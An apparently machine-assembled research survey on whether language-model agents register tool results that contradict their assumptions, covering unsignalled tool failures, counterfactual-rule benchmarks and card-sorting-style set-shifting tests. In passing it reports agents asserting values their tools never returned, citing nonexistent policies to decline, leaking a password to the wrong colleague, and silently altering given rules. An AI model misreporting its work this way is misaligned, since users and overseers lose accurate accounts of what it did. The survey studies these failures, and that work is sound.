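# Whether Language-Model Agents Notice Feedback That Contradicts Their Expectations

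## What counts as registering a contradiction

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as calling a software tool, reads the result, and chooses another action until it has finished the task. People use such agents to write code, search databases, operate websites and send invoices. Each action rests on an assumption about its effect. That assumption can be false, for example because the model learned it from old documentation, the tool broke, or the tool's maintainers changed how it works, and the result can then contradict it. An agent that registers the contradiction can often correct itself within a few steps, while one that doesn't may repeat the mistake on every later call and tell its user that all went well.

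An agent registers a contradiction when it recognizes that a result conflicts with its assumption. Evidence of this appears in its later reasoning, actions or report. An agent must complete several steps between receiving a contrary result and making a proper correction, and it can fail at any of them.

### One turn of the loop

For example, a user might ask a billing agent to invoice a client for $120. The agent's tool for creating invoices takes a field called "amount".

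The model starts from its context, which is all the text it receives for this step. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, the context holds the user's prompt, a system prompt with standing instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting tokens form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here the action is a request to create an invoice with the amount 120.

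The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool because the model cannot. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This output is the observation. The model computes its next action from the old context plus the observation, and the loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Anthropic calls one such round trip a turn, while Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply.

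The observation reaches the model as a few more lines in a long text, and the harness determines how those lines look and how long they stay there. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the content of the feedback on failed calls fixed and varied how the harness delivered it, for instance inside the tool's result or in a new message. In 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, they found that delivery alone could change the next action. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which may omit a detail from an early observation.

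The model can also compute probabilities for the tokens of an observation, even though the tool produced them. If the context suggests a total of 120.00 and the tool returns 1.20, the tokens of "1.20" should receive a low probability. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, could therefore be used to flag a possible contradiction. A low probability alone does not count as registering the contradiction, because the model can still act as if the tool had returned 120.00.

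### Where expectations come from

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe the loop with a formalism for decisions under partial information. The environment has a true state that the agent never sees in full. The agent works from a belief state *b* in its place, and computes a new one after each step:

*b*ₜ₊₁ = *L*(*b*ₜ, *m*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

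Here *a* is the action, *o* the observation that follows it, *b* the agent's beliefs, *m* its memory, *r* any reward from the environment, and *L* the update rule. An agent's expectation is whatever it assumes an action will do, whether or not it states that assumption. An agent registers a contradiction when *o* changes *b* on the point where the two conflict. Language-model agents seldom store *b* in a readable file, so observers usually have to infer the expectation, and the formalism is more useful for thinking about contradictions than for measuring them.

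The invoice agent's belief that "amount" means dollars can come from three sources. The first is training, in which the model has read code where a field of that name holds a sum in dollars. The second is its instructions, since the tool's definition in the context may read "amount in US dollars". The third is earlier events in the same session, such as five invoices that went through correctly in dollars, or the agent's own last action, which it assumes worked.

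*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of test cases for actions that have no basis in the agent's context. It describes an agent in a simulated company that has to message colleagues about their passwords. The agent tries to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the page still shows the chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumes that it has reached Mark's chat and sends Mark's password to Mike. Zhang and colleagues caution that further training can make such errors worse if it makes the model rely more on prior knowledge and less on the text in front of it.

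When maintainers change a tool, all three sources of expectation can stay the same. The model's training is over, the session's history records past successes, and the definition in the context changes only if somebody edits it and the harness passes the edit on. Even then, the old text may remain. Bolin writes that when permissions or the working directory change mid-conversation, Codex appends a message with the new setting and leaves the earlier message in place, because editing earlier text would force the model to reprocess it. The model then has to work out which of the two statements is current. If nobody announces the change, the model can detect it only from the observation.

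### Three versions of one change

Suppose the maintainers switch the amount field from dollars to cents. The agent, with no word of this, sends 120.

In version one the tool rejects the call and returns an error. This is a signalled failure, in which the observation labels the call as failed, often through a dedicated field. Woo and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has an error flag for this purpose. The agent can respond to an error message just by reading it, without any expectation about the total. A test that consists of error messages therefore cannot show whether an agent compares results with its assumptions.

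In version two the tool returns "status ok, total 1.20", and the agent has to notice for itself that 1.20 is a hundredth of the sum it meant to bill. This is an unsignalled failure, meaning a failure that arrives with a success status. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, call such failures implicit, and Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls them quiet. Examples from Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, are a negative price and an old error page that a cache serves as content. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found no dishonest answers when tools returned an error status, but many when tools returned "ok" with a damaged or missing value. People often have to catch these failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in one production system, where the best detector was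 a person who read the output.

In version three the tool returns only "status ok". The client has received an invoice for $1.20, but the tool would return the same response for an invoice for $120, so the agent cannot detect the error from the response alone. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, study the same problem in research databases. When a query misnames a filter, the database ignores the filter, counts too many records and returns a well-formed number. They point out that detecting such a fault takes further queries, because no check on the response alone can expose it.

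The further query must have an answer that would differ between dollars and cents. If the invoice agent reads its invoice back and gets "amount: 120", it learns nothing about the unit, because that entry would look the same under either one. It could instead check the page that the client sees, or the entry for an old invoice that it knows was for $50. An agent that moves on after a bare "status ok" has failed to check, which is a different weakness from failing to notice a contradiction, and a fair test distinguishes the two.

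### From evidence to correction

The path from evidence to correction has five stages. The table gives behavior that would show each stage. Its example is version two of the invoice, where the tool returns a total of 1.20.

| Stage | Behavior that shows it | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| The observation arrives | The model's context contains the evidence | "total 1.20" stands in the context |
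| The agent recognizes a mismatch | It acknowledges the problem or takes an action that targets it | It writes that the total should be 120.00 |
| It diagnoses the cause | It names a cause, or runs a test that separates possible causes | It reads the tool's current documentation and finds that the field takes cents |
| It revises its plan | Its later actions fit the corrected assumption | It cancels the wrong invoice, sends 12000, and bills the next client in cents |
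| It reports truthfully | Its message matches what the tools returned | It tells the user that an invoice for $1.20 went out first |

Arrival needs its own row because a log can contain evidence that the agent never received. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. For each run, the model classified what happened to any evidence against the error: an agent used it, acknowledged it without acting on it, or had it in its input but never mentioned it, or no agent received it. Runs in the last category give no information about the agents' ability to notice such evidence.

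*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in browsers and desktop programs, counts an agent as recognizing an error if it explicitly acknowledges the error or makes a correction that targets it. Kraishan relied on what the agent wrote. A judge model read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan concedes that this measure misses agents that notice a problem but don't mention it. The measure can also overcount, because an agent that complains about every result will be credited with noticing the faulty ones. Kraishan therefore had the judge rate fault-free runs as well, to get a baseline for false alarms.

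Diagnosis is harder to observe. An agent that finds 1.20 odd may attribute it to a discount and continue. Kraishan tried to distinguish explaining an anomaly away from merely acknowledging it, but the human coder and the judge model disagreed too often. Their kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the simpler question of whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, it was 0.69. An agent's actions may be better evidence of diagnosis than its remarks, since an agent that looks up the tool's documentation has at least begun to investigate the cause.

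A changed plan is weak evidence that an agent has registered a contradiction. Kraishan scores an agent as replanning if its first action after the fault differs from the failed one in tool or arguments. An invoice agent that sends "120.00" after "120" would count as replanning, even though it still assumes the amount should be in dollars. Wang and colleagues describe this as typical of their failed runs, in which agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused a loop, and the loop came back in a different form. The next client's invoice is a better test. If the agent sends 8000 for an $80 invoice without further prompting, it has dropped the old assumption.

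An agent can report a problem truthfully without correcting it. Sethi and Kenzhebayev score honesty separately from correctness. They count a response as dishonest if it asserts a value that the tool's output cannot support, or if it declines and cites a policy or limitation that does not exist. An agent that writes "The tool returned a total of 1.20 and I could not find out why" has truthfully reported a problem it did not solve. An agent can also correct an invoice without mentioning that the client received a wrong one.

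Task success, the usual score for agents, doesn't establish any of these stages, because an agent can succeed without noticing anything. Duan and colleagues recorded 725 errors from which agents recovered unaided, in runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. For 172 of these errors, they could not identify a moment of recognition. In one example, an agent switches back and forth between two product pages to no purpose, then picks the right product without mentioning the loop. In Kraishan's trials, with six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, agents reached the end state of a fault-free run about equally often whether or not they had treated the result as a problem, although among faults of the same type, those that noticed did somewhat better. Lax grading makes success even less informative. If the grader checks only that an invoice for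 the client exists, every agent that sent 120 will pass in versions two and three.

Task failure is also an unreliable sign that an agent missed a contradiction. An agent can notice the fault and diagnose it correctly, but still fail because no available tool will do the job. Sometimes the agent did not produce the answer that the grader scores. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of one set of 58 failed runs, a content filter had stopped the system and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

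### Passing faults and lasting changes

The right revision depends on how long the problem will last. A temporary fault clears by itself, as when a connection drops but the next call works. A lasting change, such as the switch to cents, alters how the environment responds to the same action from then on. Zhu and colleagues included both in ToolMaze, their benchmark of multi-step tool tasks, and combined each with signalled and unsignalled failures. The agent should retry after a temporary fault. After a lasting change, it should switch to another tool, or stop cleanly if there is none. Woo and colleagues add errors that name a value to change, where the agent should correct the call and resend it. They also set aside errors such as a missing file, for which the right response depends on the context.

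The invoice agent needs to correct its call rather than repeat it, because in versions two and three a second call with 120 creates a second wrong invoice. Retrying is risky even when the fault is temporary. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout does not prove that the operation failed, so an agent that repeats a payment after a timeout may pay twice.

An agent often can't tell from one observation which case it faces. If a failure is signalled, a safe retry is informative, because an error that recurs on every attempt probably reflects a lasting change. Retrying can mislead when the failure is unsignalled, since the agent can easily mistake two matching answers for confirmation. Dip and colleagues made their faults repeat on every call, so an agent that asked again got the same wrong number.

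Kraishan's corrupted values appear once, and later calls behave normally, so an agent can recover by retrying and rightly keep every belief it had about the tool. Such a trial can show whether an agent registers a bad result, but not whether it gives up an expectation that has stopped being true. Testing that requires a new rule that stays in force and that the agent encounters again.

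## Testing whether a model follows a stated rule that goes against habit

The simplest way to test how an agent handles a new rule is to state the rule. Suppose the invoice tool's definition now reads "amount in cents" and the agent still sends 120 for a $120 invoice. An agent that ignores a stated change is unlikely to adjust to an unannounced one when the only clue is a total of 1.20. Passing the test is less informative, because applying a stated rule is easier than inferring one. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), GPT-4o solved 93.1% of a set of math problems when it only had to apply a stated change, and 68.6% when it first had to infer a hidden value.

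A stated rule is counterfactual if it differs from the one that usually applied in the model's training data. It can be as ordinary as doing arithmetic in base 9.

### Building a matched pair

The standard design comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). They treat a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a correct output under a set of conditions *w*. The tester keeps *f* and *x* the same, states either the usual conditions or counterfactual ones in the prompt, and compares the model's accuracy under the two.

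Take 27 + 62. In base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right:

- Units: 7 + 2 makes nine, which is one nine and no units. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Nines: 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Eighty-ones: only the carried 1 is left. Write 1.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 25 + 56 = 81, which is 100 in base 9.

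The habitual answer is 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because it contains a 9. An answer of 80 probably means the model tried to apply the new rule but forgot to carry the 1 from the units. An answer of 108 probably means it added in base 10 and then converted the result. A tester who records only whether each answer is right can't distinguish these errors.

The pair must also have different answers under the two rules. The sum 12 + 13 is 25 in both bases, so it can't show which rule the model followed. Wu and colleagues met this problem when they asked models to program in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's success rate fell from 87.4% to 68.2% on all the problems, but from 82.5% to 40.5% on those where the original solution would fail under the new counting.

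The last component is a comprehension check, a much easier question that also has different answers under the two rules. For base 9, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. An invoice agent could be asked what value to enter to bill one dollar. If a model fails the check, its score on the main task is weak evidence of whether it can work under the new rule. GPT-3.5 got 2.7% of base-11 sums right but passed only 56% of the base-11 checks, so it may never have grasped the rule. A model that passes by counting correctly in base 9 may still be unable to carry across columns.

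### Results from 2023 and 2024

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9, although it passed 90% of the checks of whether it understood base 9.

In the chess variant, knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model must say whether a four-move opening is legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% under the usual rules to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It answered every check question about the new starting squares correctly but could barely use that information to judge the openings. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 48.9%. Its drop was smaller only because it could hardly do the ordinary task, so a small drop means little unless accuracy under the usual rules is high.

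Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced RuleBench in *Beyond Instruction Following*. Its prompts contain an if-then rule and a question that the rule answers. To make the counterfactual version, they replaced the rule's conclusion and the correct answer with a random wrong answer. For example, the conclusion of a rule about family relations might become that a male relative is a daughter-in-law. The table gives accuracy first with the true rule and then with the counterfactual one, when the prompt contained only the relevant rule.

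| Model | Criminal charges | Harmful-text categories | Family relations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 97.1 | 99.7 / 8.2 | 81.2 / 37.5 | 88.7 / 86.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.4 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 12.9 | 82.7 / 78.7 | 98.6 / 86.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.4 / 97.1 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 95.5 / 98.5 | 97.1 / 81.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2 / 62.3 | 96.1 / 100.0 | 62.2 / 39.5 | 98.9 / 79.6 |

The gap depends heavily on the task, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo often followed false rules better than its successors. GPT-4o's score of 8.2% is especially odd because it rose to 68.4% on the same counterfactual task when Sun and colleagues added two irrelevant rules to the prompt. Extra rules should make the task harder, so the low score can't be due to a simple inability to apply the rule. Safety training may have made the model less likely to put harmful text in the wrong category.

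Sun and colleagues also sorted failures by whether the model picked the wrong rule or drew the wrong conclusion from the right one. This distinction is useful for agents, which often have many tool definitions in context. An agent that consults the wrong definition needs a different fix from one that reads the right definition but bills in dollars despite it.

*KOR-BENCH* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 125 rules, with ten questions for each. The rules were written or adapted so that knowledge from training would help as little as possible. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers), scored 72.9% overall, and GPT-4o scored 58.0%. One of the five categories sets its questions in fictional worlds where the real-life answer is wrong. In that category, o1-preview scored 92.8% and GPT-4o scored 92.0%. GPT-4o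 gave the real-life answer to 4.8% of the category's questions, which accounted for more than half of its errors there.

Both models did far worse on puzzles with new rules, at 36.8% and 16.8%. This suggests that the models found it easier to set aside real-world facts than to work through a long problem. But KOR-Bench has no matched version with the usual rules, so it can't measure how much changing the rules lowers scores. The models may also have already known the fictional worlds, which come from existing films, games and series.

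### Habit or difficulty

A model may score lower under a new rule because the new task is harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model was reciting answers from training. Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 sums have more digits on average than base-10 sums, and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Two of their results are evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Sums in base 8 need carries at least as often as sums in base 9, but GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 8 is more common in computing, so the model had probably seen more of it. And after 16 worked examples, GPT-4's base-9 score rose to 88.4%, so most of those sums had been within its ability. Even so, "recitation" is a strong word for an effect of exposure. Someone who has added in base 10 since childhood will also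 be slower and less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, because practice builds skill as well as memory.

A better control keeps the computation identical. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models that accept images. It showed them the final boards of four games and asked who had won or lost. Under the inverse rules, three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe and the player with fewer pieces wins at Reversi. Average accuracy was 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones. Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up labels. For example, the models were told that the player with fewer pieces was "KAP" and asked who was KAP. With these labels, accuracy was 65.4% under the standard rules and 63.1% under the inverse ones. When Alam added that KAP meant a favorable outcome, accuracy under the inverse rules fell back to 53.5%.

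The boards and the counting were the same throughout, so difficulty can't explain most of that gap. The familiar meaning of winning evidently interfered with following the stated rule. A tester could run the same test on the invoice agent by giving the "amount" field an arbitrary name. If the agent then bills correctly in cents, the old name probably triggered the old assumption.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separated habit from unfamiliarity in another way. They gave 11 models small programs and formal rules for running them. In one version, familiar symbols traded meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar ones. Models have no old meaning for those symbols, so errors with them point to unfamiliarity, and any extra errors with the swapped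 symbols point to habit. Accuracy reached 90% under the normal rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the symbols changed and the programs grew more complex. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested open models on an easier task and found especially poor performance with both kinds of symbols, so reverting to old meanings can't be the only problem.

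A third control makes the altered task easier than the original. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles until the solution was trivial. In one example, about locker doors, Gemini answered 10 to both the original and the trivial version. Added difficulty can't explain this error. But the puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still got the edited puzzles wrong, so the failure rate on these puzzles overstates how often models make this mistake in general.

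Correct answers also need a control. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave models the premise "If cats were vegetarians" and tested whether they rated cabbages or fish as the more likely food for families to feed their cats. GPT-3 preferred cabbages in 71.3% of such items, but in only 28.0% when the next sentence began "In reality", as it should. GPT-2's rate fell only from 53.7% to 51.9%, which suggests that it was mostly reacting to the word "vegetarians". An invoice agent could likewise react to the word "cents" without applying the rule correctly, so a tester should include cases where the word appears but the old rule still holds.

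### How far the gap has closed

Newer models do better, but the gap has not disappeared. In Alam's test, the difference between standard and inverse rules was 19.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.6 for the newer GPT-5.2, which scored 88.0% under standard rules and 76.4% under inverse rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher under the inverse rules (71.7%) than the standard ones (66.8%), but both scores are low for a question with two possible answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the 14-model averages to 85.0% under standard rules and 74.1% under inverse rules, narrowing the gap only from 14.6 to 10.9 points. However, Alam capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and a model with room for longer reasoning might do better.

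Unfamiliar wording seems to affect models less than it used to. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised simple games without changing their structure. For instance, tic-tac-toe can be played by claiming numbers from a magic square, where three numbers that sum to 15 win. The disguised version added 5 to every number, which raised the winning sum to 30. Over 100 games per version, performance stayed largely the same, with exceptions including GPT-5 nano on the altered magic square. Models often identified the hidden game from its rules, and they reasoned for longer when the wording was harder. Recognizing the original game helps in these tests because no rule contradicts the usual one, but it can mislead a model when a rule does.

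Altered versions of well-known puzzles can test whether a model follows a stated rule that goes against habit. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers, and found that models more often than not kept their old reasoning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant may switch doors after the host opens one, so that switching became the wrong choice. Several models still recommended switching.

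Models can also change a rule without saying so. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash sometimes invented or "corrected" rules in the formal game descriptions they received. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether one description contained mistakes, it pointed out the missing rules, which it had not reported while doing the task. An agent that treats "amount in cents" as a typo would fail in the same way.

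The most recent models still have trouble following a false premise through a long chain of consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six of them, and even the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect. Since the test has no matched questions with true premises, the errors may come from the length of the chain rather than the premise. Repeating the base-9 and chess pairs on current models, and sorting the wrong answers by type, would give a cleaner comparison with the 2023 results.

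### When longer reasoning hurts

Longer reasoning can help a model apply a new rule, but can also lead it to reject the rule. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model dismissed that interpretation as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and went back to using the Fibonacci numbers.

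*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar problem with rules that models had to infer. Eight models read short transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that mixed normal rules with hidden special ones. For example, a chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On one of the special chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

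To explain this, Jin and colleagues model reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. Up to the sign of the noise term, the error after step *k* is

*e*ₖ = (1 − *γ*ₖ*α*ₖ)*e*ₖ₋₁ + *γ*ₖ*ε*ₖ

Here *α* measures how well the question the model asks itself targets the remaining error, *γ* is the weight it gives to its answer, and *ε* is noise in that answer. A good question reduces the error, a misleading one (with negative *α*) increases it, and every step adds noise. Jin and colleagues conclude that expected error grows beyond some best length of reasoning, but this doesn't follow from the recursion alone. If *α*, *γ* and the noise level stay constant, the expected squared error never switches from falling to rising, so a best length exists only if something changes during the reasoning, for instance if the questions get worse.

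The experiment is also weaker evidence about length than its title suggests, because it compares different models. The DeepSeek reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the judge of whether each inferred rule was correct. Each transcript followed one set of rules throughout, so no model had to stop using a rule that had worked earlier in the game.

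## Testing whether an agent infers an unannounced rule change

When nobody states the new rule, an agent has to notice that its old one has stopped working and then find a replacement. Psychologists have tested people on this since the 1940s with a card game, which researchers have also given to language models. Two benchmarks from 2026 apply the same idea to agents, one with tools that stop working and the other with business decisions whose payoffs change.

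### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sees four reference cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player must match each new card to one of them by color, shape or number. Nobody tells the player which feature counts, and the only feedback is whether each match was correct. After a run of correct matches, often ten, the rule changes without notice.

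The table follows a player who has learned to sort by color.

| Trial | Card to sort | Player's match | Feedback | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Three green circles | Two green stars (color) | Correct | This is the tenth correct match in a row, so the rule changes to shape |
| 11 | One blue star | Four blue circles (color) | Incorrect | The player could not have known about the change |
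| 12 | Four red crosses | One red triangle (color) | Incorrect | The player repeats a rule that has just failed |
| 13 | Two yellow triangles | Two green stars (number) | Incorrect | The player drops color but tries the wrong alternative |
| 14 | Three red stars | Two green stars (shape) | Correct | The player has found the new rule |

Trial 12 is a clear case of perseveration, which means continuing to apply an old rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong. Trial 11 is harder to classify. In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) count every error that follows the previous rule as perseverative, so they include trial 11. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) count only returns to a rule that feedback has shown to be wrong since the last change, so their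 count would start at trial 12.

The definition of a perseverative error affects how to read the results. Under the broader definition, even a perfect player makes about one perseverative error per change. That player then has two features left to try and picks the wrong one half the time, which adds half a non-perseverative error on average. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, used a broad definition and found that four of five models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the reverse. The models' pattern isn't necessarily a sign of rigidity, because near-perfect play would also produce it.

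### Why studies disagree

Those four models beat the 120 people that Li and colleagues tested. But in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), six other models scored far below the usual human range. The studies also used different input and prompts.

| Study | Models | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text, immediate answer | 0.3 to 0.5 rules completed in 64 trials |
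| Hao and colleagues | The same three | Text, step-by-step reasoning | 4.6 to 5.0 rules completed (people: 4.7) |
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, in two sizes each | Text, immediate answer | 27% to 44% correct (people in earlier studies: 70% to 80%) |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Text, with past choices and results in each prompt | Four models beat people and DeepSeek-R1 matched them |
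| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Text and images, with reasoning | The best models matched or beat people on text, and models did worse on images |

Whether the models could reason before answering seems to explain most of the disagreement. Letting them do so took the three models that Hao and colleagues tested from almost complete failure to human level. De Langis and colleagues ruled out step-by-step reasoning because people take the test under time pressure. Their models did little better than a player who always sorts by the same feature and is right about a third of the time. Agents can usually reason between actions, so the results with reasoning are a better guide to how agents behave. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the weakest of the five models that Li and colleagues tested.

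Both studies warned their models about a rule change, so the warning doesn't explain why their results disagree. De Langis and colleagues said the rule would change, and their models failed, while the models that passed in Li and colleagues' study were told only that it could change, not when or how. Neither study compared prompts with and without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

Hao and colleagues normally also told the models that the rule would never combine several features. When they removed this sentence from the instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6, GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 5.0 to 4.7. A player who sees color fail has only two alternatives left if combinations are ruled out, but can otherwise keep inventing complicated rules that fit the feedback so far.

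Feedback is harder to interpret when the cards are shown as images, because "incorrect" may mean either that the rule has changed or that the model misread the card. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified every card feature correctly and completed 4.8 rules from images, compared with 5.0 from text. GPT-4o, which almost always counted six cards in an image of five, completed only 2.5 from images. Haznitrama and colleagues found that weaker models made most of their errors on images after finding the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or went back to one that had failed. Automatic notes that restated the current guess and the feedback seemed to help most on the harder image version, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052).

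A model might also recognize the test from its training data and expect the rule to change. Hao and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the cards with alien planetary systems, and the results followed the same pattern. But the new version kept the same logical structure, so a capable model could still have recognized the test.

Passing the card test shows that a model can recover from an unannounced rule change when it knows the three possible rules and is told after every move whether it was right. Agents rarely have either advantage. A tool may keep returning "status ok" after its behavior changes, and the agent usually isn't given a list of possible explanations.

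### When a working tool stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the cards with tools. The agent is a scheduling assistant, and on each turn a user asks it to find a meeting time and draft, but not send, an email. It has three groups of five tools for finding free slots. All 15 take the same inputs and return results in the same format. They differ only in their descriptions and names, such as "calendar_lookup" and "slot_window_lookup". At any time, only one group works, and tools in the other two return only a failure indicator.

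Group A works for the first 15 turns, and group B works from turn 16 to turn 40. Ye then continued the saved session in three branches. In the first, A works again, as a reversal test. In the second, C works for the first time. In the third, B keeps working, as a control. After turn 65, Ye split each of the first two branches in three again in the same way, and those branches ran to turn 90. Because sibling branches share a history, comparing them isolates the effect of the latest shift. Ye ran 16 of these trees with each of four models, using Hermes Agent, an open-source harness.

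The shifts are silent in that nobody announces them and the tool descriptions stay the same. But the agent does get a signal when a tool fails, so it only has to infer that the failures will last and that another group of tools now works.

Ye's accuracy measure starts with the target share, *s*, which is the fraction of an agent's slot-finding calls that go to the working group in the period after a scheduled shift or control point. Overall accuracy is the product of the shares for all such periods:

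Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

For example, GPT-5.5 sent 52% of its calls to A after A started working again at turn 41. If it had also sent 52% to B in the previous period, its accuracy would be 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27, which is the mean Ye reports for this branch. The table gives accuracy for the three branches after turn 40, followed by the percentage of turns in the latest period that the agent completed.

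| Model | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .28 / 98% | .27 / 100% | .14 / 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .82 / 94% | .41 / 75% | .38 / 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .64 / 80% | .45 / 74% | .15 / 39% |
| MiMo V2.5 | .22 / 100% | .31 / 99% | .06 / 60% |

GPT-5.5 has low accuracy but completes most turns because it calls tools from several groups in the same turn. Ye counts a turn as complete if the agent calls at least one working slot tool, uses the necessary supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email. An agent that calls one tool from group A and one from group B on every turn will complete its task whichever group works, but its target share will be only 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three.

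GPT-5.5's accuracy was about the same whether B kept working, as in the control branch, or A came back, so its low score isn't mainly a failure to adapt. Group C was a harder test because C had never worked before. GPT-5.5 missed it on 13% of turns, and on 31% when the shift to C followed a return to A.

The tool descriptions also affect how many groups an agent calls. In two other settings, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers that could each do the whole job. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when they were described as parts of one service and about one when they were described as rivals. Calling several groups can therefore be a sensible response to what the agent has read, although it takes time and costs money.

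DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy, by contrast, fell by half when B stopped working, which is strong evidence that the shift itself caused trouble. In 12 of 16 runs it had settled on B before the shift, sending B at least 80% of its calls in turns 36 to 40. Whenever it missed C in those runs, it went back to B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had settled on B in 10 runs, and when it missed C in those runs, it went back to B 93% of the time. Returning to B after having settled on it is perseveration in the strict sense. MiMo V2.5 had settled on B in only two runs, so an inability to give up B can't explain most of its failures to find C.

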